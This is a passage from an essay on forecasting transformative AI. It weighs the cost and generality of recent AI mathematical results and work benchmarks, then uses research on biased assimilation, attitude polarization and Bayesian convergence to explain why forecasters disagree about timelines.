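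A reader of Mowshowitz's blog gave a more general reason for doubt. The reader argued that people who named a task as a test of AGI assumed only general reasoning could accomplish it, so a system that succeeds by another method hasn't shown the ability they were testing for. This is a good reason to lower a test's likelihood ratio after learning that a model passed it by such a method. But transformative AI is defined by its effects, so an unfamiliar method is evidence against it only if the method fails on other important work.

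The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* argues that announcements like OpenAI's earlier result on a problem posed by Paul Erdős need controls. Unless the company shows that older models could not have found the proof, the result "could just be a function of search". OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes effort includes no such comparison. OpenAI doesn't report what 10,000 agents running on Astra would have achieved, and it switched to a further-trained version of the new model partway through. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the success came from a better model and how much from more agents.

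Some of the best-known comments were about mathematics and should not count for either side. Terence Tao worried that even a rumour about someone's research could now "trigger a massive amount of AI-powered effort to flatten it", and that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called the day of the October release one of the biggest in mathematical history. He knew of no direct practical uses for the results, but he expected mathematical ideas to help the rest of science eventually.

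As with o3, none of these people said that the results had lengthened their timelines.

### The cost of finding and the cost of checking

The denominator matters much more for some kinds of work than for others. If every attempt costs about the same,

cost per usable result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate.

Suppose an attempt costs $500, which is within Leech and colleagues' range, and 9.3% of attempts succeed. If a computer checks the answers for almost nothing, each success costs about $5,400. If an expert has to spend $1,000 worth of time checking each answer, each success costs about $16,000.

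If the price of computation falls by 90%, an attempt costs $50. When checking is free, the cost of a success also falls by 90%, to about $540. When an expert has to check every answer, it falls by only 30%, to about $11,300. Two people who disagree about future computing prices will therefore disagree a great deal about the cost of mathematics, but less about the cost of work that people have to judge.

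Even in mathematics, checking a result isn't always easy. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and in November the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics, put the share of papers at about 45%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers and repaired 14 others. Understanding a proof can be harder than checking it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. She told her husband, Aaronson, that OpenAI's paper proving it was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

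The three releases don't form a price trend, because the problems were different:

| | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Ten open problems | Navier–Stokes | 372 open problems |
| Problems tried | About 500, by rumour | Six Millennium problems and some others | About 4,000 |
| Cost of the successes | About $2,000 in total | Millions of dollars | About $100–$1,000 each |

The August figure, from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, works out at $200 per problem. Willison read it as up to $2,000 per problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not reported how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. If the rumour of 500 attempts was right and failures cost as much as successes, each success cost about $10,000 once the failures are included. The same calculation for October gives about $1,100 to $10,800. Failures could have cost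 more than successes if the model worked longer on problems it could not solve.

Testing whether search is getting cheaper would require repeating the same proof later and comparing the bills, ideally without giving the new system access to the old answer. The October results do show that most of this mathematics did not require extreme spending. An observer who took the Navier–Stokes bill as a sign that AI could reach new results only through heavy spending should have partly reversed that update a month later. Marcus, who had objected to o3's price, did not mention cost in his October post.

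Prices also seem low enough for mathematicians to use AI widely. Aaronson expects abilities like these to spread quickly to anyone with a GPT or Claude subscription. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Work that people have to judge

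The harder question for transformative AI is whether progress extends to work whose quality computers can't check. Success in mathematics is a poor predictor of success even in some related fields. In September, Epoch AI found that Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, although programs are also fairly easy to test.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures a much wider range of work. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and reports the share on which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

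In the cost formula, this rise matters more than a large fall in computing prices. At 2.5%, a client would have to review about 40 projects to find one good enough, compared with between two and three at 41.3%. The cost per usable project falls by about 94%, even if the prices of computation and the client's time stay the same.

People with short timelines can point out that the best score rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, on work that nobody can check with a program like Lean. Even Astra, which was stronger in mathematics than in software, scored about eight times as high as the best agent of the year before.

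People with long timelines can reply that the best system still falls short on almost 59% of the projects. A freelance project also comes with a written brief and ends when the client receives the work, so it leaves out much of what an employee does over a year. Fable scored nearly twice as high as Astra, which suggests that leading in mathematics doesn't bring a lead in other work. The index can't show whether the skills of OpenAI's mathematical model carry over, because the 41.3% score came from another company's model.

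METR's report of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), covers both kinds of task, though most of its tasks involve software. It found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as in METR's original study. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On the coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. METR found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

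An optimist would expect improvement on both kinds of task if developers are finding methods that work generally. A sceptic can accept the improvement but point out that the 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers. The evidence is least precise for the tasks they disagree about most, and METR acknowledges in its title that measurement is becoming harder.

The view hardest to reconcile with the figures is that AI is advancing only where a computer can check the answer. Suppose a sceptic gives a 30% probability to the view that progress extends to work people have to judge. She thinks a score of 40% on the Remote Labor Index by November 2026 had a 50% chance if that view is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 5, so her probability rises to about 68%. These probabilities are invented for illustration. To avoid a large update, she would have to argue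 that the rise in the score was almost as likely without general progress, perhaps because developers had trained their models on very similar projects.

The results do not weaken other arguments for long timelines, such as Tadepalli's about scarce data and Narayanan and Kapoor's about slow institutions, because a freelance project tests neither. They also count against the opposite extreme view that success in mathematics already implies human-level ability at everything else, since Astra fell short of the professionals on about four projects in five.

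OpenAI could test Marcus's two possibilities more directly by running the model behind the October results on the Remote Labor Index. If the model did no better than Astra, its mathematical gains would look narrow. If it did much better, it would be very hard to argue that its abilities have "no generality whatsoever."

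## Telling biased reading from reasonable difference

Psychologists long treated divergence as a sign of bias. Ross and Anderson wrote in 1982 that it was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for taking in new evidence. Farah and George are a counterexample, but they show only that divergence can be reasonable. Someone who sees two commentators update in opposite directions after an AI release still has to work out whether they have different background assumptions or are protecting their existing beliefs.

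### The death penalty experiment

The best-known evidence of bias is an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the experimenters varied which method went with which result. For each study, the students saw the result first and then the details, some criticisms and the researchers' replies.

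Supporters and opponents of the death penalty judged the same studies differently. In the results that Guess and Coppock (2020) reproduce, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the anti-deterrence study, on scales from −8 to 8, while opponents preferred the anti-deterrence study by 1.8 points. By the end, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points less favourable.

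When the students had seen only a study's result, both groups on average reported moving toward it, even when it was unwelcome. Their views diverged after they read the study's details and criticisms of it.

Besides the false nuclear alarm described earlier, Plous's 1991 work on technological breakdowns used a real breakdown in nuclear power that had been safely contained. After reading identical descriptions of it, supporters of nuclear power became more certain that the technology was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was unsafe.

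### Reported and measured change

Lord and colleagues asked the students how much their views had changed, but did not ask for the views themselves again at the end. These can differ. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) found in four studies that people reported polarizing over the death penalty, but their answers before and after reading showed no polarization. People did not report polarizing over affirmative action.

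Greitemeyer (2014), in *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, measured both kinds of change in 662 students. They read two invented studies, one that linked violent video games to aggression and one that found no link. The belief scale ran from −5 (games strongly decrease aggression) to +5 (they strongly increase it).

| | Believers in a link | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Reported change in conviction that games increase aggression | +0.12 | −0.20 |
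| Belief before reading | 2.42 | −0.97 |
| Belief after reading | 2.02 | −0.65 |

Each side said it had moved slightly away from the other, while the measured gap between them shrank from 3.39 points to 2.67. Some of the shrinkage may be an artefact, because Greitemeyer sorted people by their first answer, and anyone who had ticked a more extreme number than they meant would tend to give a less extreme one the second time. But this could turn real polarization into a sizeable convergence only if the first answers were very noisy.

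Guess and Coppock repeated the original death penalty procedure with 118 people and found the same pattern in how people said their views had changed, with changes two to three times as large. They don't dispute the 1979 data, but they object that Lord and colleagues had no comparison group because every student read the same mixed evidence. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence, however the researchers measured change. They also say that no replication comparing people's answers before and after reading the evidence has found polarization.

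That is a little stronger than what Kuhn and Lao (1996) found in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, which is that genuine polarization occurs after mixed evidence, but infrequently. They also suggest that thinking hard about a subject may make people's views more extreme without any new evidence, which is one reason studies need a comparison group.

A commentator who says after a release that she is "more convinced than ever" is reporting a change in her own belief. Others could measure that change if she published dated probabilities, as the AI Futures Project does. Guess and Coppock point out that people can learn from a study they rate as poor, so an observer who attacks a benchmark result may still have updated on it.

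### What the readers may have assumed

People who do diverge may still have reasonable grounds. Jern and colleagues built two explanations of the death penalty result in which everyone follows Bayes' rule. In one, readers assume that researchers tend to find what experts already believe. These readers give a study a 90% chance of reaching the correct answer if the expert consensus is right, but only a 50% chance if it is wrong.

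Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the experts agree with her. When she reads two conflicting studies, the one against deterrence seems to reflect the researchers' bias, and her confidence rises to about 88%. An opponent with the reverse beliefs sees his confidence in deterrence fall from 20% to about 12%.

This explanation requires each side to think that most experts disagree with it. Some people do think this, in AI and elsewhere, but nobody asked the students in 1979 whether they did. Jern and colleagues claim only that the results can't rule out such explanations. In their 2016 draft *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra likewise argue that the experiment is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

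To control what people assumed, Jern and colleagues ran their own experiment with 417 people recruited online. In it, a patient had one of four invented diseases, two in each of two classes, and a chart of how common each disease was showed that one class was more likely. Participants said which class they thought the disease belonged to and how sure they were, saw two conflicting test results, and answered again.

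In the polarization condition, one test pointed to the most common disease in the more likely class, and the other pointed to a very rare disease in the less likely class. The two tests could not both be right, and the one pointing to the rare disease was probably wrong, so participants should have become more certain of their first answer. In the moderation condition, one test pointed to the less common disease in the more likely class, and the other pointed to the more common disease in the less likely class, so participants should have become less certain. In the control condition, the tests named only the two classes, so their results should have cancelled out.

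Some participants also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate. Among them, 43% became more certain in the polarization condition, compared with 22% in the control condition, and 63% became less certain in the moderation condition, compared with 39% in the control condition. Among participants who were not asked that question, the differences from the control condition were still statistically significant, but the most common response in the polarization condition was to become less certain (40%). Participants' prior beliefs therefore influenced which way they moved, as Bayes' rule requires, but many moved the wrong way.

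Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 people in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025). In the polarization condition, an ideal reasoner would have gone from 65% to 83% certainty. About 45% of participants became more certain, against 31% in the control condition, but the average change in certainty was not significantly larger than in the control condition. Participants polarized less than an ideal reasoner would have. A model limited to two hypotheses at a time fit their answers best.

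These experiments weaken the general case for inferring bias from divergence, since people may diverge too little as well as too much. But they used an abstract puzzle rather than a question people had argued about for years, and none of the experiments described here was about AI. They don't estimate how often bias explains opposite readings of a release.

### Unequal scrutiny and double counting

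People may also treat welcome and unwelcome evidence differently without noticing. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments against their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them and judged them weaker.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended giving extra scrutiny to results that conflict with one's views in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). People have limited time, and it makes sense to spend it on results that don't fit what they already know, just as a scientist checks the equipment after a surprising reading. The extra scrutiny often turns up another explanation for the result, which the person should then count as part of her evidence. Two people with opposite views can therefore read the same two papers, scrutinise opposite ones, and end up with different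 total evidence. Each may be responding correctly to the evidence she has.

Kelly's account works best for someone who doesn't realise that her scrutiny has been uneven. Suppose an AI sceptic spends a day studying the harness behind a high score and a minute on a report of a failure. She may be right about every flaw she finds in the harness, but she should expect that a day spent on the failure report would turn up flaws too, and allow for them before comparing the two results. If she knows her search was uneven and still counts only the flaws she found, she is treating a result she barely checked as sound.

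Fryer, Harms and Jackson model a more serious error in *Updating Beliefs When Evidence Is Open to Interpretation* (2019). Their agents receive both clear and ambiguous signals. The agents use their current beliefs to decide what an ambiguous signal probably meant, then remember it as if it had been clear.

Suppose two releases are so ambiguous that each has a likelihood ratio of 1. One observer, who gives short timelines a 60% probability, reads each release as a clear success and assigns it a ratio of 2. Her probability rises to 75% and then to 86%. Another, who starts at 40%, reads each as a clear failure and assigns it a ratio of one half. His probability falls to 25% and then to 14%. The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 71, although neither release contained any information about timelines. Both observers counted their priors twice, once when they interpreted each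 release and again when they updated on that interpretation. They would have avoided the error by recording that the releases were unclear.

Lord and colleagues made a similar complaint about their students, who trusted a study less because its result seemed implausible, then used it to strengthen the belief that had made it seem implausible. Lord and colleagues objected only to the second step. Jern and colleagues reply that an ideal reasoner in the disease experiment takes the same step. She decides that the test for the rare disease is probably wrong, and becomes surer of her diagnosis because of it. But she still gives the test some chance of being right, whereas someone who dismisses it completely will become overconfident.

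### Why a success and a failure can't support the same view

Bayes' rule requires conservation of expected evidence, the principle the commenter on METR's paper appealed to, of everyone, whatever their priors and background assumptions. Under this principle, a person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is.

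The derivation is short. Let E be a success on some test. If timelines are short, they are short either with a success or without one, so

P(S) = P(S and E) + P(S and not E).

By the definition of conditional probability, this is

P(S) = P(E) × P(S|E) + P(not E) × P(S|not E).

Suppose an observer gives short timelines a 60% probability and thinks success and failure are equally likely. If a success would raise her estimate to 70%, a failure must lower it to 50%, because 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60. Her estimate can't rise in both cases, since the average of two numbers above 60 is also above 60.

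The two movements need not be the same size. If she thinks success 80% likely and it would raise her only to 65%, failure has to lower her to 40%. People who expected a result can therefore reasonably change their minds only a little when it arrives, but they must be ready to change them a lot if it doesn't. Jurkovic's small update on o3 is consistent with the rule if he had expected such a result and its absence would have lengthened his timelines considerably.

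Farah and George both pass this test, even though they moved in opposite directions. Farah rises from 60% to 73% after the expensive win, and with the same figures she would have fallen to 49% without it. George falls from 20% to 9% after the win and would have risen to 26% without it. Each has an outcome that would count against their view. Observers who double-count their priors fail, because someone at 60% who knows the next release will be ambiguous can already predict that she will move to 75%.

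Jern and colleagues give the extreme case of a gambler who becomes more confident that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin is red, black or green. They call this "inevitable belief reinforcement", and no choice of background assumptions can make it rational.

A harder case is a 1975 experiment by Batson. Committed Christians read a story about church leaders covering up evidence that Jesus was not the son of God, and became more certain of their faith. Jern and colleagues suggest that these readers might expect true believers to have their faith challenged. In their model, a believer's confidence rises from 82% to 87% when she sees such a challenge, but it would have to fall to 76% if challenges were rare. Asking her about that case would help show whether she holds the assumption or counts everything in favour of her faith.

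Critics can misuse the rule by comparing only two outcomes when there are more. Suppose a sceptic at 20% expects a failure with 50% probability, an expensive success with 30% and a cheap success with 20%. She says a failure would lower her to 15% and an expensive success to 10%. These answers are consistent if a cheap success would raise her to 47.5%, though a critic who saw only the first two might conclude that nothing could persuade her. She is inconsistent only if she would explain away the cheap success too.

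The test detects people whose conclusion does not depend on the result. Someone can pass it and still be wrong, because even absurd likelihoods for every outcome can average out correctly.

### Dorst's defence of predictable polarization

The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks the rule itself has exceptions. In the models of Jern and colleagues and of Benoît and Dubra, an outsider who knows what evidence is coming can predict that two people will diverge, but the two can't predict it themselves. Dorst (2023) points out in *Rational Polarization* that real people often can. When he went to a liberal university in a city and his friend Dan took a bartending job in a rural town, neither had a firm view on whether guns increase safety, but both could foresee which way each of them would move.

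Someone about to spend time around people with shorter AI timelines, as Lifland once did, could likewise predict that her own would shorten. By the rule, she should either shorten them immediately or not expect them to shorten.

Dorst argues that people can rationally break the rule when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that they can't be sure how they ought to respond to it. His example is a word puzzle. Haley will see a string such as P_A_ET and has a few seconds to decide whether letters can complete it. A fair coin determines whether it has a solution. If she finds one ("planet"), she knows what to think. If she doesn't, she may have missed something, and there may be hints in the string that she can't confidently read. In Dorst's model, the right response depends on whether a word is really there:

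| | Chance | Haley's probability of a word, by Dorst's model | By the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a word | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| There is a word but she misses it | 25% | 67% | 33% |
| There is no word | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 58% | 50% |

She starts at 50% but can expect to end at 58%. Dorst proves that each update of this kind can be expected to make a person more accurate, but a long series of them can predictably lead her to views she now thinks are false. He applies this to confirmation bias. If a person's beliefs make it easier for her to recognise flaws in opposing arguments than in arguments for her own view, scrutinising the opposing ones will make her more accurate on average and also push her further towards her own view.

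*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on LessWrong, replies that the ambiguity belongs in Haley's prior. She can assign probabilities in advance to every combination of what is true and what she might notice, including a vague feeling that the string looks like a word. She can then use Bayes' rule to update on whatever she notices, and her possible conclusions will average 50%. In Dorst's model, the string has the hints exactly when a word exists, so she would already have to know the answer to respond correctly to them. The post accepts that real people can't keep track of so many probabilities and will break the rule, but counts this as falling short of rationality.

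A commenter adds that if Haley expects her confidence in heads to rise from 50% to 52%, someone could buy a bet on heads from her now for 50 cents and a bet on tails later for an expected 48 cents, paying an expected 98 cents for a certain dollar. She could refuse to commit to the later price, and Dorst maintains that his updates can't expose anyone to a sure loss. Another reader asks why she would then turn down 49 cents for something she expects to be worth less.

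The objection seems right about Haley. She can't tell the second row of the table from the third, so she can't deliberately follow advice that differs between them. The dispute matters less for AI releases, because many of their outcomes are easy to state beforehand, such as a score above 50% for less than a given cost. An observer who says that such a result is clear evidence can't also appeal to its ambiguity. Dorst's defence applies better to the slow influence of colleagues and reading. Even there, anyone who could have predicted from a commentator's workplace how her views would shift learns little when they do.

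### Checking an AI commentator

Few commentators publish probabilities for every outcome before a release, but their past statements still allow some checks for bias.

One way to detect biased reading is to check what a commentator said earlier about the opposite result. Walsh and the LessWrong commenter who expected o3's costs to fall both said what evidence would count against their views. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt have both lengthened and shortened their timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor treated both a disappointing model and a breakthrough as almost no evidence about diffusion. Bias is a concern when a commentator calls a high score meaningless because the test was too easy, then later treats a low score on a similar test as proof that progress has stopped.

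Another check is whether an observer treats developers consistently. If a high score from OpenAI shortens someone's timeline, the same score at the same cost from Anthropic or a Chinese company should usually do so too. A score can reasonably count for less if the company has a worse record of reporting its results, though this matters less when an outside group such as ARC Prize runs the test. The second company to reach a score also provides weaker evidence than the first, which already showed that the score was possible. A commentator who makes an exception should be able to give a reason of this kind and apply it when the companies' roles are reversed.

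Reasons are more convincing if the commentator gave them before knowing the result. Chollet predicted that o3 would do badly on ARC-AGI-2 before anyone had tested it fully, so he can't have chosen his view of the model to fit that score. Dropping a reason when it no longer applies can also be evidence of bias. Marcus complained about o3's price, for example, but didn't mention price in his post on OpenAI's fairly cheap October results. This is weak evidence by itself, since price was never his only objection. The same standard applies to enthusiasts. Someone who called o3's score on the first ARC test a milestone, then decided that grid puzzles were irrelevant when the released model scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, would have to explain what had changed.

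A reason first given after a release can still be correct. For example, nobody could have studied how much Astra's second harness contributed before OpenAI released the model. The timing affects how much to trust a commentator's choice of reasons, but each reason has to be judged on its own merits.

Money and reputation give both sides a motive to read releases selectively. Developers and chip makers gain customers and investment if people think AGI is close. Sceptics have audiences who follow them for their scepticism, and forecasters have published dates to defend. Gelpí and colleagues tested the effect of a personal stake on 1,206 people by telling half of them that one answer to a puzzle would mean a 5% rise in their taxes. This made no significant difference to how people revised their beliefs after seeing the evidence, but there were preliminary signs that it affected how sure they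 were beforehand. Looking only at how someone reacts to a single AI release would miss that kind of effect.

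## Whether lasting disagreement shows that likelihoods differ

The usual argument for tracing timeline disputes to likelihoods rather than priors rests on how long the disputes last. It has three premises:

1. If people agree about the likelihoods, enough evidence will bring their estimates together.
2. A great deal of public evidence about AI has arrived.
3. People still disagree about timelines.

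Lasting disagreement shows that observers differ about likelihoods only if the evidence so far is strong enough, and of the right kind, to bring observers who share likelihoods into agreement.

### When evidence brings people together

The statistician Leonard Savage stated a strong version of the first premise in 1954. He held that a person who uses Bayes' rule and gives the truth a probability above zero will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative.

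Suppose two observers count a release as good if it beats the earlier trend. They agree that 70% of releases will be good if timelines are short and 30% if they are long, and that releases are independent once the timeline is fixed. One observer starts with a 1% probability of short timelines and the other with 99%. After 20 releases, 14 of them good, the good ones outnumber the others by eight, so the combined likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)⁸, or about 880. The first observer now gives short timelines a 90% probability, and the second gives them more than 99.99%. After 40 releases with the same share of good ones, both are above 99.9%.

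Joseph Doob proved a theorem of this kind in 1949. Danenberg gives two conditions for a finite list of possibilities. The person must give every possibility a probability above zero, and no rival possibility may predict exactly the same evidence as the true one. If both hold, an endless run of independent evidence makes the person certain of the truth. Two people who meet these conditions and share the likelihoods will therefore agree in the end.

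David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree about which events have zero probability, their predictions of future observations will converge as evidence accumulates. Even people with similar views can fail to meet this condition. If one is certain that 70% of releases will be good and the other is certain that 60% will be, each gives zero probability to the long-run share that the other expects.

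Even when the condition holds, observers can agree about future signals and still disagree about the state of the world behind them, as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) stress in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. Two forecasters could come to expect the same scores next year but differ on whether those scores mean AGI is near.

People will agree about an arrival date once it has passed and is known. But both theorems describe what happens after endless evidence, and neither gives a time by which a dispute should end.

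Different likelihoods don't necessarily make a dispute permanent, either. Suppose two observers both start with a 1% probability of short timelines. One is certain that the share of good releases is 60% under short timelines and 40% under long ones, and the other is certain that it is 80% and 20%. After 20 releases, 14 of them good, the first observer is at 21% and the second is above 99%. After 60 releases, 42 of them good, both are above 99%. Each attributes the gap between the observed 70% and the share they expected to chance. In this model, people who are sure that good releases are more common under short timelines will eventually agree, however much they disagree about the strength of the evidence.

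### Doubt about what the evidence means

Acemoglu and his co-authors drop the assumption that people are sure how signals relate to the truth. In their simplest example, from an earlier version of the paper, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006), two people think a signal could appear either 70% or 30% of the time in either of two possible states. They think the 70% rate is more likely in one state and the 30% rate is more likely in the other.

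Suppose both observers think that if timelines are short, there is a 90% chance that 70% of releases will be good and a 10% chance that only 30% will be. If timelines are long, they think those chances are 10% and 90%. They agree about every likelihood, but one starts with a 60% probability of short timelines and the other with 20%.

| | Likelihood ratio | Starts at 60% | Starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
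| One good release | 1.9 | 74% | 33% |
| Seven good releases in ten | 6.9 | 91% | 63% |
| An endless run, 70% good | 9 | 93% | 69% |

After enough releases, both observers know that 70% are good. But a 70% share is only nine times as probable under short timelines as under long ones (0.9 against 0.1), and further releases can't raise that ratio. The observers will stay 24 percentage points apart, and someone who started with a 1% probability of short timelines would never get past about 8%.

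The first premise is therefore false without a further condition. These observers share all the likelihoods and have unlimited evidence, but they still disagree, entirely because of their priors.

If the observers had less doubt, the gap between them would be smaller. With 99% and 1% in place of 90% and 10%, the ratio would be 99, and they would end at 99% and 96%. But Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when people's doubts differ, even small doubts can cause large disagreement. However close two people are to certainty about what the signals mean, some pattern of small doubts will leave them far apart forever.

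In an example from the 2006 version, Judit starts with a 2/3 probability of short timelines and Karl with 1/3. Judit is almost certain that 60% of releases will be good if timelines are short and 40% if they are long. Karl is almost certain that the figures are 80% and 20%. Each also leaves a tiny chance that releases have nothing to do with timelines. If 60% of releases turn out to be good, Judit becomes almost certain that timelines are short. Karl had expected 80% or 20%, so he decides that releases are uninformative and returns to 1/3. The gap between them doubles from 33 percentage points to 67.

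If Karl had been completely certain of his figures, he would have attributed the 60% to chance and come to agree with Judit. Before the releases, each also expected to learn the truth and expected the other not to.

Disagreement can last even if both people expect the same share of good releases, because they may still interpret shares slightly above or below it differently. Whether it lasts as their doubt about the share shrinks depends on how quickly their probabilities fall off for shares they don't expect. The disagreement disappears if the probabilities follow a normal distribution, which falls off very fast, but persists if they follow one with heavier tails, such as the Pareto.

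Doubts about how to interpret evidence are reasonable. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president deciding on a promotion, who has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal would impress her and five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. Perfect scores on every benchmark might likewise lead an observer to doubt the benchmarks.

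Judit and Karl have different likelihoods, so their case somewhat supports the claim about timeline disputes. But the difference that sustains their disagreement concerns results that both thought very unlikely, and they might never have discussed it. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that people with such doubts can hold nearly the same beliefs for a long time before diverging again. A few years of convergence between forecasters therefore doesn't show that they agree about how to interpret the evidence.

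### Evidence that links two questions

Danenberg shows that people can move apart permanently on two questions at once, even if they have no doubts about the likelihoods. His example of economic and immigration policy works equally well for AI. Suppose the questions are whether AI will automate AI research by 2030, and whether it will automate most other office work by then. An optimist and a pessimist give these probabilities to the four combinations of answers:

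| | Both yes | Only research | Only other work | Both no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist before | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Optimist after | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Pessimist before | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Pessimist after | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

They then learn that either both kinds of automation will arrive or neither will. As in the policy example, the optimist rises to 3/4 on each question and the pessimist falls to 1/4, which doubles the gap between them from 25 to 50 percentage points.

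More evidence of the same kind won't narrow the gap between the observers, because it is equally probable under "both yes" and "both no". To settle the dispute, they need evidence that is more probable under one combination than the other.

Danenberg proves that when there are two yes-or-no questions, only evidence linking the answers in this way can move people's beliefs permanently apart on both. If the optimist and the pessimist had instead learned that exactly one kind of automation would happen, both would have given a yes to each question a probability of one half, ending their disagreement.

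Both examples of permanent disagreement with shared likelihoods violate Doob's second condition. In the first, "short timelines with 70% good releases" and "long timelines with 70% good releases" predict the same releases. In the second, "both yes" and "both no" predict the same evidence. When observers share likelihoods, their disagreement can last forever only if another hypothesis predicts the same evidence as the true one.

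Short and long timelines eventually predict different evidence, since the milestone either arrives by the cut-off date or doesn't, but they may predict almost the same evidence for years before that. If Tadepalli is right that METR's finding reveals little about the step from automated AI research to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, people who agree about all the likelihoods could still disagree about that step until AI systems attempt it.

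### How slowly weak evidence works

Agreement can take a long time even if short and long timelines predict different evidence. Someone who gives short timelines a 1% probability starts at odds of 1 to 99, so she needs a combined likelihood ratio above 99 to pass 50%. If each release is independent and has a ratio of 1.5, she needs twelve releases, since eleven give a combined ratio of 86 and twelve give 130. The table compares her with someone who starts at 50% and uses the same ratio.

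| Releases | Starts at 1% | Starts at 50% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 49 |
| 6 | 10% | 92% | 82 |
| 12 | 57% | 99% | 43 |
| 24 | 99% | over 99.9% | under 1 |

After six releases, the gap between the two observers is much wider than at the start, even though they agree about what each release shows. An onlooker might wrongly conclude that they interpret the releases differently.

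The ratio of two people's odds is a better guide than the gap in percentage points. The second person's odds stay 99 times the first person's because both multiply their odds by the same number at every stage. If two forecasters publish probabilities for the same event before and after a release, others can check whether the ratio of their odds has changed. If it has, they used different likelihood ratios for "the event happens" against "it doesn't", although different priors over the individual years can also make those likelihood ratios differ.

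Real releases are not independent, since a second company's success adds less evidence than the first's. Suppose the first of twelve releases has a ratio of 1.5, but each later one has a ratio of only 1.1, given the releases before it. The combined ratio is about 4.3, which moves someone who started at 1% to only about 4%. She would need 45 releases to pass 50%. Many releases also have a ratio close to 1, as the released o3's low first score on ARC-AGI-2 did, and these barely change her estimate.

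The public evidence has become much stronger since 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored his own and others' forecasts. In August 2025 he had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

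Such results show that most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. They are less conclusive about when AI will transform the economy. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and that there haven't been any.

Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest single reason for their latest revision. If its likelihood ratio was about 6, as in the earlier invented example, it shifted the odds as much as four to five releases with a ratio of 1.5 each. METR made its estimate in November 2026, so nobody can yet say that a dispute has lasted for years despite it.

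### Forecasts from 2023 to 2026

In 2021, according to the AI Futures Project's records, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029. Lifland's median for transformative AI was 2060, partly because he suspected that people who go into AI already tend to have short timelines. By July 2022 he had moved to about 2050, after underestimating progress on two benchmarks. The gap fell from 31 years in 2021 to 21 in 2022 and three in April 2025. By November 2026 both expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

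These figures seem to refute the third premise, but Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, and public evidence only partly explains why they converged. They may also still disagree somewhat. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If the two ends of that range are different authors' views, the most confident author's odds are about three and a half times the least confident author's.

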